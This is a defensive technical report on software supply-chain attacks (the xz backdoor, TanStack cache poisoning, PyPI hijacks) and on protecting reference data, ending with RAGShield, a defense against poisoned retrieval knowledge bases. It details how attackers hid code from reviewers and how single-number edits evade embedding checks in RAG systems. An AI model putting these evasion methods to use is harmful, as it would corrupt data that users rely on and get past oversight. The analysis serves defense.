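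By December 30, 2022, fourteen months after the first patch, Tan was adding changes directly to the repository. Tan first published a release in March 2023. The Intercept (2024) reported that Tan, as co-maintainer, could add code without anyone's approval.

Tan also gained some control over the project's testing. Google runs a service called OSS-Fuzz that feeds unusual input to open-source programs to find faults. In March 2023 Tan changed its settings so that bug reports about xz went to Tan. In July, for those tests only, Tan switched off a feature that the backdoor later used. Tan gave a technical conflict as the reason, which may have been true.

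### Why reviewers missed the hidden code

On February 23, 2024, Tan added the hidden code inside binary test files. A compression library needs damaged and unusual compressed files to test that it can handle them, so nobody had reason to be suspicious of new ones. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) dates the first malicious commit a month earlier, to January 22.

Reviewers can't read a binary file as text, and they had nothing to compare these files with. According to a note in the repository, written long before Tan arrived, many of the test files were handmade and there was no better source than the files themselves. A reviewer could still have asked which tests used the new files and learned that none did in version 5.6.0.

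The files were harmless until a script extracted the code from them. Tan kept that script out of the public repository and put it only in the release archive, the bundle of source files from which Linux distributions build their packages. Release archives normally contain some generated files that the repository lacks, so an extra file was not suspicious in itself. A reviewer comparing the two would have had to find one altered script among many legitimate differences.

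After the backdoor caused errors on some systems, Tan replaced two of the test files on March 9. Tan said that the originals contained random data from one machine, and that the new ones used a fixed starting value so that others could reproduce them. A reviewer who asked for the program and the starting value and tried to regenerate the files would have found that this explanation was false.

A change in readable code also got through. On February 28, Tan added a small typing error to a test program, so xz always treated a particular security feature as missing from the computer. Collin is recorded as the committer. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* suggests that he probably overlooked the error, though Tan could have forged Collin's name.

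### How Andres Freund found it

Andres Freund, a developer, noticed that remote logins on a test version of Debian were using too much processing power. Freund (2024) reports in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that a failed login took 0.807 seconds with the new library and 0.299 seconds without it. Freund had also seen errors from Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. Freund traced the delay to the xz library, and then to the test files and the altered archive.

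Freund warned Debian privately on March 28 and published the findings the next day, 34 days after the first backdoored release. By then the backdoor had reached mostly pre-release versions of Linux distributions, including the Fedora 40 beta. Freund said he was "*not* a security researcher".

Software might now find such code sooner. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which models compared the compiled library from version 5.6.0 with an earlier version. GPT-5 flagged the new version as malicious. GPT-5 mini classified it as harmless when using its own summaries of the differences, but flagged it when given GPT-5's. This is a single, famous case, and descriptions of it may have been in the models' training data. The method also looks for suspicious behavior in a program, which a wrong dose in a data file does not produce.

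### What carries over to reference data

The maintainer of a drug table can earn trust the way Tan did, and would need much less skill to misuse that trust, because changing a dose requires no hidden code or extraction script. The altered row could also appear only in the published package, as Tan's script did.

Signatures fail in the same way. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) points out that the xz release carried a genuine signature from a trusted maintainer, so a check at installation had no reason to reject it. The paper recommends requiring signatures from two of three parties, such as the maintainer, a Linux distribution's maintainer and a community auditor. Tan would then have had to deceive or recruit somebody else. But the second signer would have needed to examine the release archive, because the script was missing from the repository.

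A reviewer can read a plain-text table of doses line by line. If developers ship the same table as a database file or a prebuilt search index, it more closely resembles the xz test files, because reviewers can see that the file changed but not which dose changed.

Freund found the backdoor because its hidden code took time and caused errors when it ran on other people's machines. A wrong dose in a data file would not produce these signs, because a program looks up 60 mg as quickly as 40 mg.

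### What comparison views leave out

Besides its limits for single files, GitHub shows at most 20,000 lines or 1 MB of changes for a whole pull request, spread over at most 300 files. GitLab has similar limits, including a default of 200 KB, according to the copy of its documentation that Debian carries. GitLab collapses a file's changes once they reach a tenth of a limit, and reviewers can click to expand them. Above the limit, it marks them "Too large" and offers no way to open them on the page.

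A project can also hide files deliberately. Developers often mark files as generated because reading them line by line wastes time. GitHub then leaves their contents out of the comparison until the reviewer asks to see them. The example in GitHub's instructions is a search index, `search/index.json`, a kind of file an application might use to find reference text. One project in Chromium's source collection turns this hiding off for some generated files. According to its settings, those files include comments and examples for the documentation, which people must review because the generated text may be wrong. Projects that generate reference data for a model have the same reason to keep it visible.

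The size limits would not hide a single changed dose submitted alone, which appears as one deleted line and one added line.

### Rules about who must approve

Tan needed nobody's approval. Repository settings can now require approval, including from people who know the subject. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) describes a setting that requires a chosen number of approvals from named teams before anyone can merge changes to particular files. In GitHub's example, a data team must approve every change to database scripts. A pharmacy project could require a pharmacist's approval for changes to its dose table in the same way. An older feature, the CODEOWNERS file, lists who is responsible for each part of a project, and GitHub asks those people for reviews. GitHub recommends using the new rule to enforce reviews and CODEOWNERS to record who is responsible.

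Other recent settings close some gaps around this rule. Administrators can decide who may dismiss a review, which can stop a developer from clearing a pharmacist's objection (GitHub, *Restrict who can dismiss reviews in rulesets*, 2026). They can also block a type of file everywhere except in chosen folders (GitHub, *Push rules in rulesets now support path exceptions*, 2026), which could keep unreadable database files out of most of a project. Such a rule would not have stopped Tan, because the test folder was a legitimate place for compressed files.

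Since September, administrators have been able to count approvals from GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot, toward the required number, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The option is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. In August, GitHub (2026) extended Copilot's reviews to very large pull requests, which people find hardest to check. Projects should probably exclude reference data from automatic approval, because the models in Luo and colleagues' experiment readily used plausible false claims without comment.

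SLSA, the supply-chain specification, sets out similar requirements in its Source Track, which deals with how a project controls changes to its repository. SLSA's *Source* defines four levels, each including the ones below it:

| Level | What the project must do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Keep its files in a version control system, so that each version has a fixed identity |
| 2 | Preserve the full history and record who made each change, when and under which controls |
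| 3 | Enforce its own rules on protected branches continuously, and publish evidence of this |
| 4 | Have two trusted people agree to every change to a protected branch |

At Level 4, the author can be one of the two people. If the author revises the change during the review, the reviewer has to approve the final version.

*Reducing the Risk of Source Tampering with SLSA* (Hennen, 2025) presents controls such as code review as protection against attacks like the one on xz. Level 4 of SLSA's Source Track would have made Tan's work harder, since Collin or another trusted person would have had to approve the test files. But SLSA requires a readable comparison only for plain text and recommends one for other formats, so a second person could have approved the test files without being able to read them. The Source Track also doesn't cover a script that exists only in the release archive. Exposing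 such a script requires build provenance, a record of what went into the package.

The specification has two further gaps for reference data. It recommends that reviews cover at least security but does not mention factual accuracy. It also allows a project to exempt trusted automated programs from review, including ones that import code from elsewhere. A program that imports a supplier's drug data every week could receive the same exemption, so its updates would enter the project without human review.

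Adoption is at an early stage. The highest level in SLSA's first version included two-person review (SLSA, *Requirements*), but version 1.0 dropped all source requirements to focus on how projects build packages. Version 1.2 restored them in November 2025 (SLSA, 2025). According to Ecosyste.ms, SLSA's own tool for applying the source track was still labeled a proof of concept in July 2026. The format for certifying a project's level also lists values only up to Level 3, so a project that requires two-person review has no standard SLSA value for reporting it.

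### How often reviewers find planted faults

A required approval helps only if the reviewer notices the fault. In *Less is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues tested this with 150 people, most of them experienced developers. Each reviewed 160 lines of code containing two planted security faults. One wrote users' passwords to an error log, and the other protected passwords with MD5, a method long known to be weak.

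| Instructions | People | Found the logged passwords | Found the weak method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Same, with a 7-item checklist suited to the code | 41 | 46% | 68% |

Telling people what to look for made them much more likely to find faults, but neither checklist added a significant improvement. The paper's summary describes the effect as an eightfold rise in the probability of finding a fault, but the figure is actually a rise in the odds. The share of people who found the weak method roughly tripled, though more than half of those given instructions still missed the logged passwords.

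The only reviewer in the first group to find the logged passwords worked at a bank that sent staff warnings about that exact mistake. Others said they lacked the knowledge or had assumed someone else would check security. A developer asked to approve a drug table may similarly assume that the supplier or a pharmacist has checked the doses.

Reviewers may do better at work, where mistakes have consequences, or worse, because real changes are often much longer. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021) gives both cautions about its own, similar experiment. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites research in which 54% of reviews failed to detect bugs. All these results are for code, and the same reviewers might do worse on a table of doses unless they are instructed to check each value against its source.

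Reviewers also have more code to read than they used to. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined pull requests from open-source AI projects run by 224 organizations. The amount of code submitted by regular contributors rose by a median of 183% between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. About 80% of pull requests without detected AI use received a review from another person, the same share as before, but reviewers wrote fewer comments per line of code. This is consistent with less careful reading but doesn't prove it.

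Accounts that merged at least 300 requests in a quarter, usually by automation, had the lowest review rate, with other people reviewing fewer than 30% of those requests. A program that regularly updates reference data would work in much the same way.

### One wrong value in 10,000 rows

Checks designed for data can find errors that an ordinary code review misses. Suppose the pharmacy's table has 10,000 rows and a quarterly update from its supplier correctly changes 300 doses. The person preparing the update also changes one other dose from 40 mg to 60 mg and saves the rows in a different order.

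**Comparison by record.** An ordinary comparison works line by line, so reordering the rows makes almost all of them look changed. It could show nearly 10,000 deleted lines and as many added ones. At 60 bytes a line, that is about 1.2 MB, more than twice what GitHub will show for one file. A comparison by record matches rows by an identifier, such as a product code, regardless of their order, and lists the 301 changed doses with their old and new values.

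The list is readable, but the false dose looks like the 300 correct ones. At two minutes each, a reviewer would need about ten hours to look them all up. A reviewer who checked 30 at random would have a 10% chance of including the false one. Comparing the list with the previous release also can't reveal an error that both contain.

The project keeps a program that converts the supplier's file into the table. A separate machine gets the original file directly from the supplier, rebuilds the table with that program, and compares its hash with that of the submitted table. The false dose makes the hashes differ, so the check fails. Comparing the two tables record by record then shows a single difference, 40 mg against 60 mg, so nobody has to look up the 300 genuine changes.

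For this to work, the conversion must produce identical bytes every time. The program has to fix the row order and number format, and omit details such as the time of the run. Developers also need to keep the exact version of the supplier's file. If pharmacists correct some doses by hand, they should record the corrections in a separate file for the program to apply, and that file needs its own review. Otherwise legitimate corrections would make the hashes differ and people would learn to ignore the warning, much as extra files in the xz archive attracted no attention.

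Rebuilding the table doesn't reveal a false value in the corrections file or a malicious change to the conversion program, but the file and the program are normally much shorter than the table, so a person can realistically read them. Rebuilding from source would also have disabled the xz backdoor, because the script that extracted the hidden code was in the release archive but not in the repository. Arch Linux began building xz from the repository on March 28, 2024.

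Range and unit checks can reject a dose that is negative, has no unit or exceeds a limit. A single limit for all medicines has to be high enough for the largest legitimate dose, so it would stop very few errors. A separate limit of 50 mg for this medicine would catch the change to 60 mg, but somebody would have to research and maintain thousands of such limits. A rule that needs less work is to flag any dose that changes by more than 25% between releases. It would catch a jump from 40 mg to 60 mg, a 50% rise, but miss the same increase spread over two releases, from 40 to 49 mg and then from 49 to 60 mg. A unit check should also compare each unit with the one in the previous release, because "40 g" is correctly written but a thousand times the correct dose of 40 mg.

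Suppose the developers write 200 known-answer tests, each a question about a different row, and look up the correct answers independently. If the false row could be any of the 10,000, the chance that one of the questions covers it is 2%. Even if the developers chose a new random 200 for every release, they would need 35 releases, almost nine years of quarterly updates, to have a better than even chance of finding the error. It makes more sense to test the medicines that users ask about most and those for which a mistake would be most dangerous.

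These tests can find problems that checks on the file can't, because they use the finished application. If a correct table accompanies an old search index, for example, the application may give an outdated dose and fail the test. But a model sometimes ignores a false reference and answers correctly from its own knowledge, as in *ClashEval*. The test should therefore check the retrieved row as well as the answer. An attacker who can read the test questions can poison a row that none of them covers.

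A second approver from the subject field, such as a pharmacist, can judge whether 60 mg is reasonable and knows where to look it up. Because of the rebuild, the pharmacist could concentrate on the one unexplained difference. The experiment by Braz and colleagues suggests giving a specific instruction, such as to compare the changed dose with the current product label, instead of just asking for approval. The pharmacist may still miss an error through haste or misplaced trust in a colleague.

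Each control works differently if two maintainers collude, or if the mistake was already in the supplier's file.

| Control | Two maintainers collude | The supplier's file already says 60 mg |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison by record | They approve the change, but anyone with both releases can still find it | Lists the change once, when it first arrives |
| Rebuilding from the source | They can disable the project's check, but an outsider with the supplier's file can repeat it | Finds nothing, because the hashes match |
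| Range and unit checks | They can stay within the limits or change them | Finds the error only if it breaks a limit |
| Known-answer tests | They can avoid the tested rows or change the expected answers | Finds a tested error if the expected answer came from another source |
| Subject approver | No protection if the approver is one of them | Can find it by checking a different source |

One person with two accounts may be able to get around a two-person review. The attacker behind the Jia Tan account probably controlled several other identities, and one of those might in time have become a second trusted reviewer. Projects can make this harder by requiring an approver whose identity and employment they have verified, such as a registered pharmacist, though a volunteer project may not have one.

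A project needs a second source to find a supplier's errors. It could compare its table with another supplier's and send only the entries that differ to the pharmacist. This comparison would miss a wrong dose that both suppliers had copied from an outdated label.

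## The TanStack compromise and what signatures prove

Users of xz had no easy way to tell which files in the release archive had come from the public repository. Publishers on npm can now supply that information automatically, in a signed record that links each package to a repository, a commit and a build job. In May 2026 attackers published malicious TanStack packages with genuine records of this kind.

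### How a build service signs a release

Maintainers have commonly signed packages with a key they kept themselves. Anyone who stole the key could sign anything, and the signature did not show what source code the package came from. GitHub's *Introducing npm package provenance* (2023) describes a replacement in which the build service signs each release and nobody has to look after a key.

The maintainer first registers a trusted publisher with npm. According to GitHub (2025), this means entering the repository, the name of its workflow file (which lists the steps of an automated job) and the environment in which the job runs. npm then accepts releases from that workflow without a stored password or token. A release goes through these steps:

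1. The build service, such as GitHub Actions, starts the job and gives it a short-lived identity token.
2. The job creates a key for this release only. Sigstore, a project that provides free signing tools and services, checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the key to the job.
3. The job signs an attestation in SLSA's format, which includes the package's hash, and deletes the key.
4. Sigstore enters the attestation in a public log designed to expose later tampering.
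5. npm checks the signature and the job's identity, then accepts the package.

The attestation in GitHub's example lists the package's name and version, the repository, the branch, the commit, the workflow file and the run number. With trusted publishing, npm creates the attestation by default. The job's identity therefore both authorizes the upload and backs the signature.

A developer can check the attestations of installed packages with `npm audit signatures`. npm's *Generating provenance statements* shows sample output in which all 1,267 packages in a project have valid registry signatures, but only 74 have valid attestations. This is an example, not a survey, and the share may be higher today. npm also warns that provenance doesn't guarantee that a package is free of malicious code. It gives the developer a verified link to the source and build instructions, but somebody still has to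 read them to check for malicious code.

A valid attestation may also come from the wrong builder. SLSA (2026) therefore advises users to specify which builder they expect for each package and to reject anything else, instead of only checking that a valid attestation exists.

### What a lockfile adds

Between updates, a lockfile with hashes makes the installer refuse an altered file, no matter who signed it. A list of version numbers gives weaker protection. Many Python developers use `pip freeze` to lock their dependencies, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) points out that the command records versions without hashes and so does not produce a lockfile.

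Many installations have no such protection. PyPI reported that attackers published malicious releases of two Python packages, LiteLLM and Telnyx, after a token leaked. Users downloaded the bad LiteLLM versions more than 119,000 times in 2 hours 32 minutes. PyPI estimates from LiteLLM's normal traffic that 40% to 50% of installations were fetching whatever version was newest. The estimate assumes that traffic was normal during the attack, but even half that share would be many machines.

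The protection ends when a developer accepts a malicious update, because the lockfile then records the malicious file's hash. TanStack's advisory, *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (OSV, 2026), therefore told users to pin versions published before the attack, delete their lockfiles and reinstall.

### Eighty-four releases in six minutes

Tanner Linsley published TanStack's account on May 11, 2026, the day of the attack, and traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces it. The attackers got into the release job through files it reused from an earlier job, and they never had a maintainer's npm password or token.

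On May 10, an attacker copied the TanStack Router repository under an unrelated name. The next morning, the attacker opened a pull request from the copy. One of TanStack's automated jobs ran the attacker's code to measure how large the software would be with the proposed change. That code altered a cache, a store of downloaded files that later jobs reuse to save time. The attacker then removed all changes from the pull request and closed it about 40 minutes after opening it, but the altered cache remained.

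The altered cache remained in place for almost eight hours. At 19:15 and 19:16 UTC a maintainer merged two harmless changes from other people, and each merge started the release job. The job restored the cache, which put the attacker's program on the build machine. The program took the job's identity token and used it to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages directly to npm in two batches, at 19:20 and 19:26.

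Code review could not have stopped this, because nobody merged the attacker's code. Even the two-person approval in SLSA's Source Track would have applied only to the two harmless changes.

The malicious program ran when a developer or an automated build installed one of the packages. It collected credentials for cloud services, GitHub, npm and remote logins, sent them to the attackers, and tried to publish infected versions of other packages that the victim maintained. Neither the postmortem nor the advisory mentions altered documentation or agent skills. The attackers controlled every file in the packages they published, so they could have altered these too, and TanStack Intent would have passed an altered skill to agents.

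### Who noticed, and when

Linsley wrote that TanStack had no internal alert for unexpected releases and learned of the attack from a third party. In the summary, Linsley credits Ashish Kurmi of the security company StepSecurity and gives a detection time of under 20 minutes. In the same document's timeline, however, a researcher called "carlini" opened a public report at about 19:50, half an hour after the first batch and 24 minutes after the second. Kurmi (2026) attributes StepSecurity's discovery to its automated package analyst. Appwrite reports the earliest claim, by the security company Socket, that its scanner flagged every malicious version within six minutes of publication. Several parties may well have found the packages independently.

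TanStack's maintainers responded at about 20:00. By 21:00 they had scanned all 295 of their packages, and by 21:30 they had identified the altered cache and deleted every cache in their repositories. Removing the bad packages took longer because npm does not let maintainers withdraw a version that other packages depend on. TanStack had to mark the versions as unsafe and wait for npm's security team to take them down. Linsley wrote that this let people install them for hours longer.

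The maintainers were also lucky that the malicious program broke the project's tests. Both release jobs failed as a result, and the normal publishing step never ran. Linsley thought a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

Even a short exposure led to further breaches. The SANS Internet Storm Center reports that attackers used credentials stolen through TanStack to publish a malicious version of Nx Console, a Visual Studio Code extension, on May 18, which they then used to break into GitHub itself. The monitoring company Grafana Labs received a ransom demand. The company reports in its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) that the intrusion was limited to its GitHub environment and did not reach customers' production systems.

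Someone with stolen GitHub credentials could also commit a false dose under a maintainer's name. The next release would then carry an accurate attestation pointing to that commit.

### Changes after the attack

TanStack rewrote the job that had run the stranger's code, pinned the outside build tools it uses to exact versions, and added checks on which repository a job belongs to. It also introduced stricter controls on publishing, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). Linsley had called the lack of review for individual releases a weakness. Once a maintainer sets up trusted publishing, any code running in the approved workflow can obtain a token and publish.

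GitHub, which owns npm, changed its services over the following months. Most of the changes would have hindered the TanStack attack, but some would not help against an altered dose in the reference data.

| Change | Against the TanStack attack | Against an altered dose |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs started by untrusted people can't write to the shared cache | Closes the route into the release job | Closes the same route |
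| Risky jobs refuse to fetch strangers' code by default | Blocks the first step | Blocks the same step |
| A person must approve each staged release (optional) | Holds the release for approval | Holds it, but the approver has to notice the number |
| npm 12 turns off installation scripts by default | Stops the program from running at installation | No effect, because a table doesn't need to run |

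Since September npm has also required a completed malware scan before anyone can approve a staged release (GitHub, *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm*, 2026), but a table with a wrong dose would pass that scan.

The first two changes in the table protect data as well as code because they work regardless of what the attacker wants to publish. Approval could also protect data if the approver sees a record-by-record comparison, but a maintainer who expects a release may approve it without checking.

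### Why the attestations were accurate

The attestations correctly showed that TanStack's release job ran in TanStack's repository, from the approved workflow, and that the job's identity authorized the uploads. They did not show whether the job had reused altered files, because the format ties a package to a source and a build, and the cache was neither part of the source nor a step in the workflow. GitHub's 2023 example lists a single input, the repository at a particular commit.

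The signature also covers the whole job. The normal publishing step had not run when the attacker's program published the packages, but both would have used the same identity. A user who followed SLSA's advice and required the expected builder would still have accepted the malicious versions. Linsley suggested checking for releases that come from an unexpected workflow step, which would require more detailed records.

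A stricter build service could have blocked the attack. SLSA, which defines separate levels for builds and source code, explains that Build Level 2 doesn't require builds to be isolated from each other or the signing identity to be out of reach of the build's own steps. Build Level 3 requires both, and the attackers exploited the difference. A service that met the Level 3 requirements would not have let the pull request affect the release job or the attacker's program take the token. SLSA's explanation is therefore more convincing than the conclusion that Level 3 had failed, which others could easily have drawn from Kurmi's report that the malicious packages carried valid Level 3 attestations.

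### What provenance still stops

GitHub introduced npm provenance mainly to counter the use of stolen credentials. In 2023 it observed that attackers rarely altered source code and more often used a stolen login to publish a malicious version. Provenance helps because someone who uploads a package from their own computer can't produce an attestation from the project's build service.

Attackers did this to durabletask, another Microsoft package, in May 2026. They used the real publishing credentials to upload three malicious versions to PyPI within 35 minutes. StepSecurity found no matching tag, release or build run in Microsoft's repository. PyPI recommends trusted publishing partly because it lets users notice when a release has skipped the usual workflow. LiteLLM and Telnyx both adopted trusted publishing after they were attacked.

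A missing attestation is a warning only if earlier versions had one and somebody checks. Maintainers can also stop npm from accepting ordinary tokens for their packages. But until September 2026, an npm package could have only one trusted publishing configuration, so some maintainers with separate workflows, such as one for test releases, kept a long-lived token for the workflows it didn't cover. A thief could use such a token to bypass the build service.

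For the pharmacy's dose table, the value of these checks depends on where the figure changes from 40 mg to 60 mg.

| Where the dose changes | Provenance check | Lockfile |
|---|---|---|
| In the repository, before the build | Passes and identifies the commit | Accepts the release when a developer updates |
| Inside the build job, as at TanStack | Passes, but the packaged table differs from the one in the commit | Accepts the release when a developer updates |
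| In a package uploaded with a stolen token | Fails if the user requires the expected workflow | Accepts the release when a developer updates |
| In a copy altered after publication | Fails because the hash is different | Refuses the file if it already holds the correct hash |

An edit made inside the build job can be easier to detect in data than in code. A build often transforms code so heavily that the packaged files look nothing like the source, but it may copy a table of doses unchanged. In that case, anyone could hash the table in the commit named in the attestation and compare the result with the hash of the table in the package. If the hashes differ, something altered the table between the commit and the package. The malicious TanStack packages would have failed a similar comparison, since each contained a script of about 2.3 MB and a dependency that the project had never declared.

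The user needs the attestation to know which commit to use in this comparison. If the build turns the table into a database or a search index, the user has to repeat that conversion before comparing, as in the earlier example of rebuilding a table from the supplier's file.

Provenance also saves investigators time. The identity behind the TanStack releases pointed to one workflow, and the postmortem lists the two runs that published them. The maintainers found the altered cache about 100 minutes after the public report, without first searching the computers of all seven people who could publish. If somebody reports a wrong dose, investigators can use the attestations to trace each release to a commit. The repository's history then shows when the row changed, which account changed it, who approved the change and which releases are affected. Investigators of the lead reminder at the Boston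 hospital had to get this information from old backup tapes.

### Microsoft's agent-framework in November

On November 17, 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of agent-framework, Microsoft's Python toolkit for building AI agents. According to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework*, the package has 192,534 downloads a month, and three security companies (StepSecurity, OX Security and Socket) detected the malicious versions. The malicious code ran whenever Python started on an affected machine, even if no program used the toolkit. It collected stored credentials and requested new ones from cloud services, while the toolkit still worked normally.

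PyPI quarantined version 1.26.1 after 31 minutes. Two minutes later the attacker uploaded version 1.26.2, with the code moved to a less conspicuous place, and PyPI quarantined that after about eight minutes. TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* reports these times and estimates about 150 downloads, based on an average of 287 an hour. At that rate, there would have been 148 downloads in the first 31 minutes and about 187 for both versions. Both figures are rough, because projects with lockfiles would not have taken the new versions, while security scanners would have downloaded them at once.

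The reports don't explain how the attacker got the right to publish, so it is unclear whether a provenance check would have exposed the releases, as it could have with durabletask, or accepted them, as with TanStack. Infobae's *Una herramienta de Microsoft escondía malware capaz de robar claves de GitHub* (2026) reports that Microsoft told The Register it had made some repositories private during its investigation. The toolkit's repository was still closed at the end of November, and ETN's *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen* reports that Microsoft could not say when it would reopen.

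### Why the scanners were fast

Scanners probably found these packages quickly because the attackers had added code that behaved like malware. The TanStack packages contained a large, deliberately unreadable script, ran it during installation, searched for passwords and sent data to an outside network. Part of the program was an exact copy of one used in a March 2025 attack, which Linsley thought had made it easier to identify. The agent-framework releases added a file that ran at startup and also collected credentials. A changed dose would have none of these features. However, none of the attackers changed a fact, so nobody knows how long that would have taken to find, and this explanation for the quick detection is an inference.

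Recognizable code doesn't guarantee a fast response. PyPI received its first report about LiteLLM after 1 hour 19 minutes and took 3 hours 42 minutes to quarantine Telnyx, although that package stole credentials too. The number of people watching a package and the speed at which a registry acts on their reports must also matter. The eight minutes for the second agent-framework release may simply reflect that people were already looking at the first.

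A more serious objection is that newer scanners use language models, which can read both tables and code. Such a scanner could compare two releases and report that a maximum dose had risen by half. But it would need the current drug label or another source to decide whether the new figure was wrong, and it would have to check every legitimate change the same way. Companies could build a service like that for drug data. The scanners in these incidents were looking for malicious behavior, so their speed is little evidence of how well such a service would perform.

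### Waiting before installing an update

Because malware is detected quickly, waiting to install new versions is an effective defense. PyPI recommends a "dependency cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore any version published in, say, the last three days. This gives researchers time to find a bad release and the registry time to remove it. Since July 2026, Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, has by default waited three days before proposing a new version.

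Three days would have been long enough for every quarantined release described here. Telnyx was available the longest, at 3 hours 42 minutes. For TanStack, a public report appeared within half an hour, and the maintainers were marking the bad versions as unsafe within two hours.

The delay works only if somebody examines the release while others wait. Suppose that on each day there is a probability *p* that somebody discovers a wrong dose and the publisher withdraws the release. The chance that this happens within *d* days is:

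1 − (1 − *p*)^*d*

If *p* is 1%, a three-day delay catches the error 3% of the time, and a team would have to wait 69 days for an even chance. The 1% is invented, but it may be too high for one wrong dose among 10,000. *p* could also fall as more people adopt the delay. Scanners examine a package whether or not anybody uses it, but people tend to notice a wrong dose when an application gives it to them. If every application waits three days, no user sees the new figure during that time, so nobody can complain about it.

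GitHub notes that attackers rely on speed to spread their malware before anyone notices. Someone who alters a dose doesn't need to hurry, because the false figure works as well on the fourth day as on the first.

A team can use the delay to do its own checking. Three days is enough to look up all 300 doses in the earlier quarterly update example, and more than enough to rebuild the table from the supplier's file or run known-answer tests on the new version. If the checks aren't finished by then, the release should stay out of the application.

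Waiting also does harm when the new release corrects an error. If the pharmacy application is giving 180 wrong answers a day and the publisher fixes the dose, a three-day delay allows another 540. Dependabot proposes security updates immediately, but a corrected dose would normally arrive as an ordinary update and be delayed. Publishers of reference data should announce urgent corrections separately, so that a team can check the one changed row and override the delay.

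## RAGShield and the signing of documents in a knowledge base

An npm attestation covers a whole package, which may contain thousands of reference documents from different sources. In April 2026 Patil proposed RAGShield, which applies supply-chain methods to reference text by giving every document in a knowledge base its own signed record. A program can then check who published a document before a model reads it. Patil intended RAGShield for government services, such as assistants that answer questions about taxes and benefits.

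Two months before RAGShield, a separate paper with almost the same name, *RAG Shield* (2026), combined document signatures, a check for unusual content and a search that favors authoritative sources.

### How RAGShield works

When somebody adds a document, RAGShield first checks its signed record, which ties the document to its source. It rejects documents whose record is missing or forged. In *RAGtrap*, Kapelinski and Kreutz give a complete example of such a record from their own similar system. It lists the web address the text came from, the name of the source, the hash of the text, the time of entry and the results of automatic checks. One signature covers all of these fields, so anyone with the public key can detect a later change to the record.

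RAGShield also uses trust-weighted search, which ranks passages by where they came from as well as by their similarity to the question. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

ranking score = similarity to the question × trust in the source

Suppose that signed documents have a trust of 1 and unsigned ones 0.6. A true, signed passage with a similarity of 0.62 scores 0.62. A false, unsigned passage written to match the question might have a similarity of 0.95, but it scores only 0.57 and ranks lower. If unsigned documents had a trust of 0.7, the false passage would score 0.665 and rank higher. Weights low enough to stop every crafted passage would also bury useful unsigned documents.

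Neither the signature nor the weighting works against an insider, whose documents have genuine signatures and full trust. For these cases RAGShield has three checks on the content of each new document:

- **Contradiction.** The program compares the new document's embedding with those of existing documents. A similarity between 0.55 and 0.92 counts as a sign of contradiction, because the two texts are close enough to share a subject but different enough to disagree about it.
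- **Corroboration.** The program looks for other documents that support the new one.
- **Distance from the topic's center.** The program measures how far the new document lies from the middle of the group of documents on its topic. An outlier is suspicious.

All three checks rely on embeddings, so they can detect a document that differs noticeably from its neighbors but don't examine the figures in it.

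### The test of RAGShield

Patil tested the design on 500 passages, 200 questions and 63 attack documents, with five types of attacker. Signing alone stopped the outsiders. Insiders still succeeded on 8% of questions, and insiders who adapted their documents to the defense succeeded on 11%, the same rates as with no defense. With every part of RAGShield switched on, the success rate was 0% for all five types of attacker.

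Even without a defense, the attack success rates are low compared with the 88% to 99% in PoisonedRAG. With 63 attack documents divided among five types of attacker, most of the 200 questions probably had no false document aimed at them. The full system's improvement against ordinary insiders is based on 16 answers, which is 8% of 200. Zero successes in 200 questions is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.9%.

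When Patil switched off signing and kept only the content checks, the attack success rate was still 0%, so the test doesn't show that a knowledge base needs signatures. Signing may be useful outside the test, though. If a new document is the only one on its subject, the content checks have nothing to compare it with, and a missing signature may be the only warning. Patil's attack documents evidently did not include enough such cases to show a difference.

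Patil also simulated the signatures, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well the system would work when an organization has to issue keys, replace lost ones and cancel stolen ones. The rival defenses were simulations too, so RAGShield's lead over them is weak evidence that it works better. Kapelinski and Kreutz found no RAGShield software to run, so they had to compare it with their own system without testing it.

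A different problem is that Patil's Theorem 1 caps an attacker's success rate at the share of documents that are unsigned, even though a search doesn't pick documents at random. One unsigned passage that closely matches a popular question can rank first every time someone asks it. In PoisonedRAG's test on Natural Questions, the false passages made up about 0.02% of the knowledge base and changed 97% of the answers. Trust weighting would have lowered their scores, but whether they were still retrieved would depend on the weights and the competing passages, not on their share of the knowledge base.

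The theorem clearly holds only when every document is signed. An attacker without a key then cannot add a passage, so the attack's success rate is zero. This also assumes that nobody steals a key and that every key holder is honest, which is false when the attacker is an insider with a key.

### Why the altered numbers got through

Patil reported one attack that RAGShield did not stop. An insider changed single numbers in 20 documents already in the knowledge base, and the attack succeeded on 17.5% of questions. Of Patil's tests, this one is most similar to the altered dose in the pharmacy example.

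The failure happened mainly because the content checks run only when a document enters the knowledge base. These 20 documents had entered earlier, when they were correct. Changing a number did not count as adding a document, so no check ran.

Running the checks again would not have helped. The old and new versions had an average similarity of 0.9964, well above 0.92, the upper limit of the contradiction band. The corroboration check might even have counted an old copy as support for the new one. The altered document also stayed in nearly the same place relative to the topic's center.

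Raising the top of the band would not solve the problem. At 0.999, the check would flag reprints, corrected spelling mistakes and most routine updates, and would still miss some false figures. In later work on American tax documents, Patil found that changing a deduction by $50,000 left a similarity of 0.9998.

The 17.5% success rate probably understates the danger to anyone who asks about an altered fact. Only 20 of the 500 passages were false, and the attack could hardly affect questions about the other 480. If Patil used all 200 questions, the attack succeeded on 35 of them. If, say, 40 of the 200 concerned the false passages, the success rate among those 40 would be 88%.

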